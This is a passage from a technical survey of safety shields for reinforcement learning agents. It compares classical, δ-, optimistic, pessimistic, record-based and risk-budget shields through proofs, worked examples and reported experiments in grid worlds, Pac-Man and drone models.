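No shielded agent broke a rule. In the 9 × 9 grid, the robot had to visit coloured regions in a given order. An unshielded robot with large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the maximum reward, while the shielded one did and learned faster. In the 15 × 9 grid, only a shielded robot that ranked three actions and received no penalty for actions the shield corrected found the best path. The other shielded robots learned worse paths, so the way a shield corrects actions and whether those actions are penalised can affect what an agent learns.

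The car used a neural network to choose its heading. Without a shield, it was still crashing at the end of training, whereas with one it never crashed and learned faster. In Seaquest, the shield made no difference to the score. The agent's only input was the screen, but the shield read the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of divers directly from the simulator. A physical robot would have to estimate such quantities from its sensors.

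In the two grid worlds, the shield's model matched the environment exactly, so the proof already guaranteed that there would be no violations. These results therefore provide little evidence about safety under realistic conditions. They are more informative about learning speed, since they show that a shield need not slow learning down and can speed it up.

### More recent tests

Könighofer and colleagues report a similar effect with a drone that must deliver a package while avoiding buildings and a second drone. The shield is designed for a second drone that tries to collide, so the guarantee holds however that drone behaves. Over five training runs, the shielded agent never collided. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and reached a similar reward, but it took much longer to learn.

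Pranger and Könighofer found a wider gap in a grid world where an adversary tries to catch the agent. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach its goal, while the unshielded one was still being caught regularly at the end of training. In both tests, avoiding the opponent was the hardest part of the task, and the shield handled that part. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a shield can also slow learning, because unsafe states may contain useful information about the task and a restrictive shield may keep the agent from exploring enough to find the best policy.

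Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge that few reinforcement learning researchers use shields. They blame the lack of convenient software and the expertise required to write a formal model. Their library, TempestPy, computes shields and connects them to standard training software. It includes a tool that generates the model automatically for a collection of grid worlds, but someone still has to write the model for any other environment.

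### When no action is free of risk

The two-route robot cannot have a zero-risk shield. Both routes can end in a crash, so the backward search marks the starting point as dangerous and allows no action there. Könighofer and colleagues say the practical solution in such cases is to relax the safety requirement. An engineer could also omit the rare crash on the long route from the model. The shield would then allow the long route, but its guarantee would fail on one trip in a hundred.

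A better option is to allow only the least risky actions. Heck and colleagues define an action a as safe in state s if

Σ P(s' | s, a) · V_min(s') = V_min(s),

where the sum runs over all next states s'. In other words, the agent can still achieve the lowest possible risk after taking the action. Since no allowed action adds to this risk, an agent that takes only such actions has a total risk of exactly V_min. Pranger and Könighofer use the same idea as a fallback for states where no action meets the required threshold.

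Only the long route keeps the two-route robot's risk at V_min, so the shield forces the robot to take it on every trip. The robot then earns 6 instead of the 7.78 possible with a risk limit of 0.05.

A classical shield can be very restrictive even where zero risk is achievable. Heck and colleagues tested it on four models with a "greedy" agent trained only to maximise reward, and the shield reduced the risk to zero in all four.

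| Model | States | Greedy agent's risk without a shield | Share of its actions the shield allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with slippery cells and a pit | 15 | 12.5% | 2.0% |
| Power management of a battery-driven device | 797 | 47.9% | 77.1% |
| Drone delivery, small version | 1,859 | 24.0% | 20.7% |
| Drone delivery, large version | About 87,000 | 91.2% | 16.0% |

In the corridor, the shield rejected 98 per cent of the agent's actions to prevent a fall that happened on only one run in eight. A shield can reject far fewer actions if the agent is itself cautious. In the large drone model, the shield allowed 98.7 per cent of the actions of an agent trained to prefer safe choices. In the corridor, however, it allowed such an agent no more actions than it allowed the greedy one.

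In the second drone experiment by Könighofer and colleagues, wind had a 5 per cent chance of pushing the drone off course. The zero-risk shield made the drone fly all the way around a building, and the drone earned less reward than it did with shields that tolerated a small risk and let it fly between the buildings.

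## Shields that tolerate a small probability of harm

A shield that tolerates no risk can leave the two-route robot with no allowed action, or send a drone around a building because of a wind that rarely matters. Engineers may prefer to accept a small probability of harm, such as the robot's limit of 0.05. The simplest design allows every action whose own risk is small. Such shields have prevented many accidents in simulation, but small risks add up, and the total can far exceed the limit. Heck and colleagues proved in 2026 that, for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are models in which no shield can enforce the limit without restricting some safe policies.

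### Judging each action by its own risk

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, introduced the δ-shield. A model checker first computes the minimal risk V_min for every state. The risk of an action is then the lowest risk that the agent can still achieve after taking it:

Q_min(s, a) = Σ P(s' | s, a) · V_min(s')

The shield allows the action if

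δ · Q_min(s, a) ≤ V_min(s),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 the shield allows only the least risky actions, with δ = 0.5 it also allows actions up to twice as risky, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing.

The rule compares actions with each other because in some states all of them are dangerous. Suppose a ghost has cornered Pac-Man, who can turn left with a capture risk of 0.6 or right with a risk of 0.9. A fixed limit of 0.05 would block both moves. A δ-shield with δ = 0.8 allows the left turn and blocks the right, because 0.8 · 0.9 = 0.72, which is more than 0.6. The least risky action always passes, so the agent always has a move and can keep its risk as low as it could without the shield.

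For the two-route robot, V_min is 0.01 and the short route has a risk of 0.1. If δ is at most 0.1, the shield allows the short route. A robot that only maximises reward then takes it on every trip, and its risk is twice the limit. If δ is larger, the shield blocks the short route, so the robot always takes the long route and earns 6.

Heck and colleagues apply the same test to the agent's probability distribution over actions instead of to each action separately. If the robot proposes the short route with probability p, its risk is 0.01 + 0.09p, and with δ = 0.2 the shield accepts any p up to 4/9. The optimal mix happens to be p = 4/9. However, the robot has to propose that mix itself, because a shield that rejects a distribution falls back on the least risky actions. The match between the shield's limit and the optimal mix also depends on the robot making only one decision.

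The ratio test has another weakness. When zero risk is achievable, so that V_min(s) = 0, no risky action passes for any positive δ, and the shield behaves like a classical one. An additive δ-shield avoids this by allowing actions whose risk exceeds the minimum by at most a fixed amount.

### Pac-Man and forklifts

Jansen and colleagues tested their shield in the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. To predict the ghosts' moves, they recorded each ghost in small mazes and counted how often it took each direction, given Pac-Man's approximate position. If a ghost with Pac-Man nearby to the north went north in 30 of 40 cases, the model gives that move a probability of 0.75. They then used the same counts for larger mazes.

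The shield used a horizon of only ten steps. Over an unlimited horizon, the probability of capture is often 1 whatever the player does, and errors in the learned model would accumulate. Jansen and colleagues also lowered δ whenever the agent stopped making progress and restored it afterwards.

The player was a simple learning agent that used three features, such as the distance to the nearest dot. It earned 10 points per dot, lost 1 per step, gained 500 for clearing the maze and lost 500 if a ghost caught it. The table gives averages over 300 training games.

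| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% | 10 min |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% | 18 min |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% | 61 min |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% | 5.5 h |

The shield raised the score in every maze, and Jansen and colleagues report that shielded learning needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes. But in the largest maze, the ghosts caught Pac-Man in nearly every game with or without the shield. To finish with a score of 340 despite being caught, Pac-Man must have eaten at least 84 dots, compared with at least 37 at the unshielded average score, so the shield delayed capture but did not prevent it. With three or four ghosts, a ten-step horizon was too short to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded.

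In a second test, a forklift collected packages in a warehouse where other forklifts were driving. Corridors could be too narrow for two forklifts to pass, and all the forklifts had to use the same exit. Jansen and colleagues computed the shield only for the crossings nearest the exit. Without a shield, the forklift delivered all its packages in 16 per cent of training episodes. This rose to 31 per cent with two shielded crossings and 71 per cent with eight, and shielding more crossings had little effect. Since an episode ended only with full delivery or a collision, the forklift still crashed in 29 per cent of episodes with eight shielded crossings.

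These experiments show that a δ-shield can greatly reduce accidents and help a weak agent learn. They do not test whether the shield can keep total risk below a chosen limit, and δ does not set such a limit.

### How small risks add up

Jansen and colleagues warn that a series of bad choices can violate the safety requirement with high probability even if each choice passes the test. This can happen because Q_min assumes the best possible behaviour from the next step onwards, and the shield repeats that assumption at every step.

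Suppose δ is 0.5 and the agent can move through a series of states whose minimal risks are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08. Each move doubles the minimal risk, so the shield allows all three. The agent then has a risk of at least 0.08, and no choice of later actions can reduce it to 0.05.

The additive version has the same problem. In the gambling example from the section on linear programming, each gamble ends in a crash with probability 0.01, so an additive shield with a margin of 0.05 allows every one. Over 50 steps the crash probability reaches 1 − 0.99^50, or about 0.39, nearly eight times the limit.

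Könighofer and colleagues discuss the choice behind such designs with a thought experiment. A policy meets a risk limit of 0.1 over four steps if it takes a risky action B at most once. When the agent proposes B at its second step, the shield has three options:

1. Allow B, because the agent can still meet the limit by avoiding B from then on.
2. Allow B only if the agent did not take it at the first step.
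3. Never allow B.

They choose the first option and acknowledge that an agent may then take B at every step and break the limit. The second option keeps the limit, but Könighofer and colleagues object that it restricts the agent because of dangers it has already survived, and that such policies tend to be conservative and hard to compute. The third option works in this example, but in other models it can block every action even though safe policies exist.

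The limit applies to the probability of a crash over the whole task, calculated before the start. By that measure, five gambles use up 0.049 of the permitted 0.05, whether or not the agent survives them. The objection still has some force, because the sixth gamble is exactly as dangerous as the first, and an observer who arrives after five lucky gambles has no reason to treat it differently.

Jansen and colleagues consider a stricter test, which assumes the worst possible behaviour after each action. If the risk stays below a threshold even then, later choices cannot push it above that threshold. This test can leave the agent with no allowed action, and they note that it may be too restrictive to be useful.

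### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

A classical shield keeps the probability of harm at zero without changing any safe policy. Jansen and colleagues noted in the conference version of *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020) that no notion of a maximally permissive policy exists for probabilistic guarantees. Heck and colleagues later proved this with a five-state model.

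From the start state, the agent moves at random to a left or a right branch with equal probability. In each branch it can take a cautious action, which ends the task safely, or a fatal action, which always leads to the bad state. The risk limit is 0.5. There are four deterministic policies.

| Action on the left | Action on the right | Total risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | 0 | Yes |
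| Fatal | Cautious | 0.5 | Yes |
| Cautious | Fatal | 0.5 | Yes |
| Fatal | Fatal | 1 | No |

Suppose a shield leaves every safe policy unchanged. It must then allow the fatal action in the left branch, because the agent may be following the second policy, which is safe. It must also allow the fatal action in the right branch, because the agent may be following the third policy, which is also safe. The shield therefore never changes the actions of an agent that follows the fourth policy, and that agent ends in the bad state with certainty. A shield that prevents this must block the fatal action in at least one branch, which changes a safe policy.

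The argument works for every limit strictly between 0 and 1. For a limit of 0.05, suppose the agent enters each of the two branches with probability 0.05 and otherwise, with probability 0.9, finishes safely. Taking the fatal action in only one branch then gives a total risk of 0.05, and taking it in both gives 0.1.

The limit applies to the total risk over all possible paths, but the shield has information about only one of them. The correct decision in the left branch depends on what the agent would have done in the right branch, which the shield never observes. More computing power would not provide this information. A program that could query the agent's policy in every state could calculate the total risk, so the theorem would not apply to it, but it would have to repeat the calculation each time the agent learned something new.

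### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield can use an assumption about the agent's behavior on unobserved paths in place of the missing information. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield calculates as if the agent had behaved as safely as possible on those paths, and their pessimistic shield as if it had behaved as dangerously as possible.

The optimistic shield keeps a running total called the incurred risk:

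incurred risk = Σ P(h_k) · [ Q_min(s_k, d_k) − V_min(s_k) ]

The sum covers the steps of the current run, including the proposed one. Here d_k is the agent's choice at step k, which may be random, and P(h_k) is the probability of the path up to that step given the earlier choices. The term in brackets is the risk that the choice adds beyond the unavoidable minimum. The shield allows a choice if the total is at most ν − V_min(s_0), the part of the limit left after the minimal risk from the start state s_0.

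The pessimistic shield uses V_max, the highest risk that any policy can reach, and Q_max, the highest risk still possible after a choice. It adds up the incurred safety:

incurred safety = Σ P(h_k) · [ V_max(s_k) − Q_max(s_k, d_k) ]

This total measures how much danger the agent's choices have ruled out. The shield allows a risky choice only once the total is at least V_max(s_0) − ν. Until then, it restricts the agent to the least risky actions.

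For the two-route robot, the optimistic condition is 0.09p ≤ 0.04 and the pessimistic one is 0.09 · (1 − p) ≥ 0.05. Both let the robot take the short route with probability at most 4/9. The two shields agree because the robot makes only one decision, so there are no other paths to make assumptions about.

The optimistic and pessimistic shields disagree in the five-state model. The fatal action on the left adds an incurred risk of 0.5 · 1 = 0.5, which is exactly the available amount, so the optimistic shield allows it. This shield also allows the fatal action on the right, and an agent that takes the fatal action in both branches always reaches the bad state. The pessimistic shield requires an incurred safety of 0.5. Even a cautious action on the left only just meets this requirement, so the shield blocks any choice that gives the fatal action a positive probability.

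The optimistic shield never changes a safe policy, but it offers only weak safety, which means that the choices on the current path must be consistent with some safe policy. The pessimistic shield enforces the limit but offers only weak permissiveness, so it may block a choice whenever the choices so far are consistent with some unsafe policy. If the limit is zero, both are identical to the classical shield.

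Weak safety can offer almost no protection. In the gambling example, the incurred risk after n gambles is 1 − 0.99^n, so the optimistic shield correctly allows five gambles and blocks the sixth. If we add a light that turns red or green at random after every step, unconnected with the danger, the shield stops working. Each step halves the probability of any particular sequence of colours, so later gambles add less and less to the incurred risk, which never exceeds 0.01/(1 − 0.495) ≈ 0.02. The shield therefore allows the agent to gamble forever, and a crash is practically certain.

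The pessimistic shield has the opposite problem: it never allows a gamble, although five would be within the limit. An agent without a time limit can always decide to gamble indefinitely later, so V_max stays at 1 and no action rules out any danger.

### Dividing the risk in advance

The pessimistic shield is stricter than necessary. In the five-state model, a shield could allow the fatal action on the left and forbid it on the right, and the risk would never exceed 0.5. More generally, it could allow the fatal action with probability at most p on the left and at most 1 − p on the right, for any p between 0 and 1. The total risk is then at most

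0.5 · p + 0.5 · (1 − p) = 0.5.

Heck and colleagues call such shields saturated, meaning that they are safe and cannot allow any additional policy without becoming unsafe. Each value of p gives a different saturated shield, and none allows every policy that another allows. An engineer who expects the fatal action to earn more on the left could set p to 1. The theorem still applies, because this shield blocks a policy that takes the fatal action only on the right.

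Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists for every model and every risk limit. The general proof relies on the axiom of choice and gives no procedure for finding the shield. If the agent can never return to an earlier state, a linear program can find a saturated shield by treating each path as a separate state. However, a task of 50 steps with two possible outcomes per step has about 10^15 paths.

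### Building a safe shield from recorded behaviour

Most of those paths may be irrelevant to a particular agent. Heck and colleagues therefore build shields from records of what the agent has proposed and the paths on which it proposed it. Their offline construction works as follows:

1. It starts with a shield that allows only the least risky actions.
2. It takes the next recorded choice and provisionally allows it, together with the choices that led up to it.
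3. It computes the highest risk of any policy that the enlarged shield would allow.
4. If this risk is at most ν, it keeps the addition. Otherwise it discards it.

In the third step, the algorithm works backwards through the recorded paths. At each path it takes the most dangerous action the shield allows. Where the record ends, it uses V_min, because the shield permits only the least risky actions there. This calculation covers all paths together, which a shield cannot do at run time.

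Suppose the records for the two-route robot contain proposals to take the short route with probability 0.3 and with probability 0.6. The construction keeps the first, which has a risk of 0.037, and discards the second, which has a risk of 0.064. The shield can also allow every probability between 0 and 0.3, since mixing two allowed choices never raises the worst-case risk. It must solve a small linear program at run time to check whether a proposal is such a mixture. If the robot only ever proposes taking the short route with certainty, the construction discards that too, and the robot stays on the long route.

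The order of the records affects which risks the shield allows. In the five-state model, if the fatal action on the left comes first, the construction accepts it and must then reject the one on the right. A useless risk early in the list can therefore use up the allowance for a valuable one later. Heck and colleagues suggest filtering the early records with another shield. The resulting shield makes the same decisions on the recorded choices as some saturated shield.

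An unshielded agent can produce the records harmlessly in a simulator, but on a physical machine it would cause the accidents that the shield is meant to prevent. The online construction avoids this by starting without data. It uses the strictest shield for the first episode, adds the proposals from that episode to the shield if they pass the test, and uses the enlarged shield in the next episode. A risky choice on a new path is therefore blocked the first time the agent proposes it but may be allowed from the next episode.

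Heck and colleagues show that updating the shield immediately, so that the agent need not wait, breaks the guarantee. An agent in the left branch would propose the fatal action, the construction would compute a worst-case risk of 0.5, and the shield would allow the action. If chance had taken the agent to the right branch instead, the same calculation would have allowed the fatal action there. The shield would again depend on the path, and the total risk would be 1.

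Keeping each shield fixed for a whole episode ensures that the risk of that episode stays within the limit, but it does not cap the total number of accidents during training. With a limit of 0.05 per episode, an agent that trains for 1,000 episodes may have 50 accidents on average without violating the guarantee.

Both constructions normally record the full path, so information learned about a state on one path does not carry over to another. A memoryless shield uses only the current state. It needs less memory and generalises faster, but a choice it allows once in a state is allowed on every visit, so the risk can add up to a high total. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead add information about the permitted risk to the state.

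### Risk and permissiveness in the tests

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on the corridor, power-management and drone models from their tests of the classical shield. They used the same greedy and cautious agents, and added one that acts at random. The offline shields used a million recorded steps per agent. The table shows results for the greedy agent with a risk limit of 20 per cent. Each pair gives the risk with the shield, then the share of proposed actions that the shield allowed.

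| Model | Risk without a shield | Additive δ-shield | Online shield | Offline shield | Memoryless shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 12.5% / 73.5% | 12.5% / 93.6% | 12.5% / 96.8% | 12.5% / 73.5% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 47.9% / 100% | 6.2% / 87.0% | 9.7% / 90.8% | 15.5% / 92.4% |
| Small drone model | 24.0% | 24.0% / 100% | 16.0% / 53.8% | 20.0% / 65.6% | 5.4% / 23.9% |
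| Large drone model | 91.2% | 13.9% / 91.5% | 19.7% / 73.3% | 20.0% / 74.3% | 0% / 16.0% |

The additive δ-shield exceeded the risk limit in two of the four models because it allowed every choice. In the power-management model, it exceeded every limit tested. With a limit of 1 per cent, the greedy agent still had a risk of 47.9 per cent. The multiplicative δ-shield was too strict. It blocked every risky choice, whatever the value of δ, because zero risk is achievable in all four models.

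The optimistic shield often had almost no effect on risk. With a limit of 5 per cent, it reduced the random agent's risk in the corridor only from 73.3 to 73.1 per cent. With a limit of 20 per cent, the greedy agent in the large drone model still had a risk of 58.6 per cent. These environments are highly random, so individual paths quickly become improbable, as with the random light. The pessimistic shield was about as restrictive as the classical one throughout.

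The online and offline shields stayed within the risk limit and were usually the most permissive of the shields that did, but they still interfered unnecessarily. In the corridor, the greedy agent's risk without a shield was 12.5 per cent, already below the 20 per cent limit, yet the offline shield blocked about 3 per cent of its actions and the memoryless shield blocked more than a quarter.

A shield without a guarantee sometimes allowed more actions at a lower risk. In the large drone model, the additive δ-shield allowed 91.5 per cent of the greedy agent's actions at a lower risk than the offline shield, which allowed only 74.3 per cent. For the random agent in the small drone model, the offline shield was no more permissive than the classical one even after a million steps. A random agent rarely follows the same path twice, which probably explains why the offline shield's records helped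 so little. The memoryless shield, which does not need repeated paths, allowed 81.2 per cent of that agent's actions at a limit of 20 per cent, compared with 72.2 per cent for the offline shield.

The advantage over the classical shield also shrinks as the limit becomes stricter. The next table shows the share of the greedy agent's actions that each shield allowed.

| Model | Classical shield | Offline, 1% limit | Offline, 5% limit | Offline, 20% limit |
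|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 77.1% | 79.2% | 84.8% | 90.8% |
| Small drone model | 20.7% | 21.8% | 25.9% | 65.6% |
| Large drone model | 16.0% | 16.0% | 25.6% | 74.3% |

At a limit of 1 per cent there is hardly any difference. Jansen and colleagues give an even stricter limit, a collision probability of 0.5 per cent, as sensible for an autonomous taxi. On this evidence, a safe probabilistic shield gives a reckless agent much more freedom only where engineers can accept a fairly high risk. The share of allowed actions is also an imperfect measure of usefulness, because one blocked action may affect the reward more than many others.

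### Time, memory and data

The shields needed little computing time. Computing V_min took under a second for each model, including the large drone model with about 87,000 states. On a single processor core, the classical shield processed between 2,200 and 2,900 queries per second, including simulation time. The offline shield processed at least 1,600 per second, and the online shield, which also updates itself, processed about 700 in the slowest case.

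Long episodes slow the online shield because it must process longer paths. In the small drone model, it processed 2,200 queries per second with 10-step episodes but only 300 with 200-step episodes. Even the slower rate takes less than four milliseconds per query, which is fast enough for a robot that makes ten decisions a second.

The classical shield used at most about 11 megabytes of memory. The shields built from records used up to 432 megabytes, and the amount depended more on the recorded behaviour than on the size of the model. The online shield used 432 megabytes for the small drone model but 99 for the large one, which has almost 50 times as many states. In the power-management model, dropping the path history reduced memory use from 391 megabytes to 27.

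In most cases, 40,000 recorded steps (800 episodes of 50 steps) brought the offline shield close to its final permissiveness at the 20 per cent limit, but the greedy agent in the small drone model needed more. All these figures assume that the engineers know the transition probabilities exactly. A classical shield needs only a list of possible outcomes, but a shield that tolerates a 5 per cent risk needs probabilities accurate enough to distinguish a 5 per cent risk from a 10 per cent one.

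## Shields that track a remaining risk budget

Heck and colleagues' online and offline shields use records of the agent's past choices to decide which risks to allow. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead make the agent commit in advance to how it will allocate risk. Each state carries a risk budget q, the highest permitted probability of reaching a bad state from there, and before every step the agent divides this budget among the possible next states.

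Any reinforcement learning algorithm can train under this rule. Every policy it tries stays within the risk limit, and the best safe policy remains available. However, the agent has more to learn, and engineers must know the safety dynamics, which are the part of the transition model that determines whether the agent reaches a bad state.

### The budget rule

The state becomes a pair (s, q), and the agent starts with q = ν, the risk limit. At each step it chooses a probability π(a) for each action and an allowance q(s') for each possible next state. The choice must satisfy

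Σ_a π(a) · Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) · q(s') ≤ q

and

q(s') ≥ U(s') for every s',

where U(s') is an upper bound on the minimal risk V_min(s'). The expected allowance may therefore not exceed the current budget, and the agent may not enter a state with an allowance that no policy could meet. In a bad state U is 1, so a bad state always needs an allowance of 1. After the step, the allowance for the state the agent has reached becomes its new budget.

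The two-route robot starts with a budget of 0.05. A crash needs an allowance of 1, and a safe arrival needs none. If the robot takes the short route with probability p, the rule becomes 0.1p + 0.01 · (1 − p) ≤ 0.05, so p can be at most 4/9. The optimal mix uses p = 4/9 and earns 7.78.

The robot does not have to learn the number 4/9, because the shield calculates the mix. One inequality never requires mixing more than two actions, so in Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' implementation the agent in effect chooses a preferred action and a fallback. If the preferred action alone would exceed the budget and the fallback alone would not, the shield mixes them, giving the preferred action the highest probability that stays within the budget. A δ-shield, by contrast, can only accept or reject a mix that the robot proposes.

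In the gambling example, the agent does not need to count its gambles because it tracks its remaining budget. With a crash probability of 0.01 per gamble and a budget of 0.05, the agent can gamble if its next budget q' satisfies 0.01 · 1 + 0.99 · q' ≤ 0.05, so q' is at most 0.0404. After five gambles it has about 0.001 left, which is too little for a certain sixth gamble but enough to gamble with probability 0.1. The random light that disabled the optimistic shield does not disable this one. The agent can give red a larger budget than green, as long as the average over the two colours does not exceed its current budget.

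### Why the total risk stays within the limit

The safety proof shows that, for every n, an agent in state (s, q) reaches a bad state within n steps with probability at most q. For n = 0, this is true because the probability is 1 in a bad state, where q is also 1, and 0 everywhere else.

Suppose the claim holds for n steps. The probability of harm within n + 1 steps is the average, over the possible next states, of the probability of harm within n steps from there. Each of these probabilities is at most that state's allowance, and the allowances average at most q, so the claim holds for n + 1 steps and, by induction, for any number of steps. Since the agent starts with q = ν, its total risk is at most ν.

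The proof does not depend on how well the agent has learned, so an untrained neural network stays within the limit from the first episode.

### Dividing the budget between branches

Suppose the robot first receives an order, which is equally likely to be ordinary or urgent, and then chooses a route. The crash probabilities are the same as before. The long route earns 6 for either order, while the short route earns 10 for an ordinary order and 20 for an urgent one. Before the order arrives, the robot must choose an allowance for each case, and the two allowances may average at most 0.05.

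| Allowance, ordinary order | Allowance, urgent order | Short route, ordinary order | Short route, urgent order | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 10.00 |
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 8/9 | Never | 7.78 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | Never | 8/9 | 12.22 |

All three divisions have a total risk of 0.05. The last one earns the most because an extra 0.01 of risk adds 1.56 to the reward on an urgent order but only 0.44 on an ordinary one. The agent can learn this from its rewards. Its risk on an urgent order is then 0.09, nearly twice the limit. This is allowed because the limit applies to the average over both orders.

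In McMahan and Zhu's budget for accumulated cost, the costs incurred determine what is left, whereas here the agent decides how much risk to keep for each outcome. *RECREG* (2026) divides the limit over time steps instead of branches. Step t receives a budget ε_t, and the total risk stays within the limit if these budgets add up to no more than the limit. Such a schedule can waste risk. For example, if 50 steps share a limit of 0.05 equally, each gets 0.001, which is too little to take a gamble with a higher risk with certainty even once.

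### Why the best policy remains available

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues show that a safe shield need not block the most rewarding safe policy, because suitable allowances exist for every safe policy. They set the allowance for each next state to the policy's own risk from that state. These risks average exactly to the policy's current risk, and none is below V_min, so the policy satisfies the rule if U equals V_min. It also earns the same reward as it does without the shield. Since every policy under the shield is safe, the best of them is also the best safe policy for the original problem. This policy needs no memory beyond the current state and budget.

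In practice, U is slightly higher than V_min, which reduces the reward. Suppose the two-route robot's U is 0.001 after a safe arrival, where the true risk is 0. The robot must then reserve some of its budget for a danger that does not exist. The highest permitted probability of taking the short route falls from 0.444 to 0.434, and the reward falls from 7.78 to 7.74.

According to the optimality theorem, this loss vanishes as U approaches V_min if some policy has a risk strictly below the limit (Slater's condition here). The two-route robot violates this condition when the limit is 0.01, because its minimal risk is also 0.01. Even a tiny overestimate at the start would then exceed the whole budget. The theorem gives no practical rule for how accurate U must be to keep the loss below a given amount.

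This result is compatible with the impossibility theorem of Heck and colleagues, which concerns shields that receive only the path so far and the agent's proposed choice. In their five-state model, an agent needs an allowance of 1 to take the fatal action in the left branch, which uses up the whole limit of 0.5 and leaves 0 for the right branch. The agent must set both allowances before chance selects the branch, so it cannot have the full allowance in both.

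If the agent chooses the wrong allowances, the shield will still block a safe policy. An agent that reserves its whole budget for the left branch cannot take the fatal action on the right, even if it would have been cautious on the left. Optimality requires only that the right allowances exist and that the agent learns them. An allowance of p on the left and 1 − p on the right permits the same choices as one of Heck and colleagues' saturated shields, so training amounts to a search for the saturated shield with the highest reward. Engineers therefore cannot add this shield to a finished agent without also adding something that supplies the allowances.

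### A risk estimate that is never too low

The budget rule requires an upper bound on V_min, but ordinary value iteration approaches V_min from below. It starts with a risk of 1 in the bad states and 0 everywhere else. After n sweeps, the value of a state is the lowest achievable probability of reaching a bad state within n steps, so it excludes the risk of reaching one later.

*Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* (Haddad and Monmege, 2016) gives an example that can be pictured as a row of 21 cells with a pit at one end and an exit at the other. From the middle cell, the agent moves one cell to either side with equal probability. From any other cell between the ends, it moves one cell further from the middle with probability 0.5 and otherwise returns to the middle. By symmetry, an agent that starts in the middle falls into the pit with probability 0.5.

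The model checker PRISM stopped when two successive sweeps differed by less than a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.001, it stopped after ten sweeps and returned 0.000977, the probability of ten moves in a row towards the pit. With a test based on relative change, it ran for 780 sweeps but still returned only 0.198. Both times it reported convergence without a warning. In *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, Baier, Klein and colleagues tried a similar example with 41 states and got about 0.194 from PRISM and 0 from another tool, MRMC. They also found inaccurate results on standard benchmarks.

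A shield that used the estimate after ten sweeps could let an agent enter the middle cell with an allowance of 0.000977. After one step towards the pit, the agent would have a budget of at most 0.0020, but the smallest allowances for the next two cells would average 0.0024, so the shield would have no action left to permit. The agent would already face a risk of about 0.5.

To prevent this, U must also satisfy

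min_a Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) · U(s') ≤ U(s)

in every state that is not bad. Some action then always fits the budget. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call such a bound inductive.

Haddad and Monmege's interval iteration produces inductive bounds by computing a second sequence of values that bounds the risk from above. This sequence starts at 1 everywhere except in states known to have zero risk, so every run that has not yet reached safety counts as a failure. Each sweep can only lower the values, which is the inductive condition. The algorithm stops when the upper and lower values differ by at most a chosen tolerance in every state. For the 21 cells and a tolerance of 0.001, it took 10,548 sweeps and placed the risk between 0.4995 and 0.5005.

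The upper sequence can get stuck if the agent can stay somewhere forever. A parked robot has zero risk, but if the estimate for its cell starts at 1, the estimated risk of staying there remains 1 after every sweep. Haddad and Monmege therefore first find all groups of states where the agent can remain forever without harm and merge them into a single state with zero risk.

Reliable bounds can take many sweeps. A row of 41 cells would need about 11 million sweeps at the same tolerance, because the agent would have to make 20 consecutive moves in one direction to reach an end. If the upper sequence stops early, the shield is still safe but stricter than necessary, and it may be unusable if the bound at the start exceeds the limit.

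Other algorithms also give upper bounds. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) runs ordinary value iteration, guesses an upper bound from the result, and then proves the guess correct. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) computes upper bounds alongside the lower ones. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues report that none of the three algorithms, including interval iteration, is fastest overall.

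### Experiments

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues computed U with interval iteration and trained the agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO). They compared this agent with unshielded PPO, CPO, and PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to PPO.

| Environment | States | Risk limit | Maximum episode length | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb grid, small | 81 | 0.05 | 100 | 25,000 |
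| Bridge over lava, two versions | 400 | 0.01 | 600 | 200,000 |
| Media streaming | 462 | 0.001 | 40 | 25,000 |
| Bomb grid, large | 900 | 0.05 | 250 | 100,000 |
| Pac-Man with one ghost | Over 100,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 500,000 |

A move goes in a random other direction with probability 0.1 in the bomb grids and 0.04 in the bridge tasks. In media streaming, the "unsafe" event is using the fast service on more than half of the 40 steps.

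As the proof guarantees, the shielded agent stayed within the risk limit throughout training in every environment. The limit applies to each episode, so it permits an average of 12.5 explosions in 250 episodes of the small bomb grid. In the bomb and bridge tasks, the shielded agent reached the maximum reward of 1 or came close. In media streaming, where it lost 1 for every step with an empty buffer, its reward improved but stayed below zero.

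Shielded PPO learned slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO in most tasks and much more slowly in the bridge tasks, partly because it had a harder problem to solve there. The unshielded agent quickly learned to walk straight across the lava, while the shielded one had to find the bridge or a way around. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues report that shielded PPO needed at most 100,000 steps to converge.

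CPO and PPO-Lagrangian appeared to learn the constraint, but the shielded agent clearly outperformed both in all the tasks. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest that the two algorithms converge slowly when the safety requirement is very restrictive. The small amount of data per update may also have contributed. Both algorithms used 2,048 steps per update, little more than three full-length bridge episodes. An agent exactly at the limit of 0.01 would fall into the lava about once in a hundred episodes, so most updates would contain no information about whether it was meeting the limit.

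Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also tested a looser limit of 0.5 with 20,000 steps per update, but averaged only three runs. CPO then found the optimal policy in the small bomb grid and in media streaming, though much more slowly than the shielded agent, and kept its cost roughly within the limit. PPO-Lagrangian did not converge in either. Neither algorithm converged within a million steps in the large bomb grid or the two bridge tasks.

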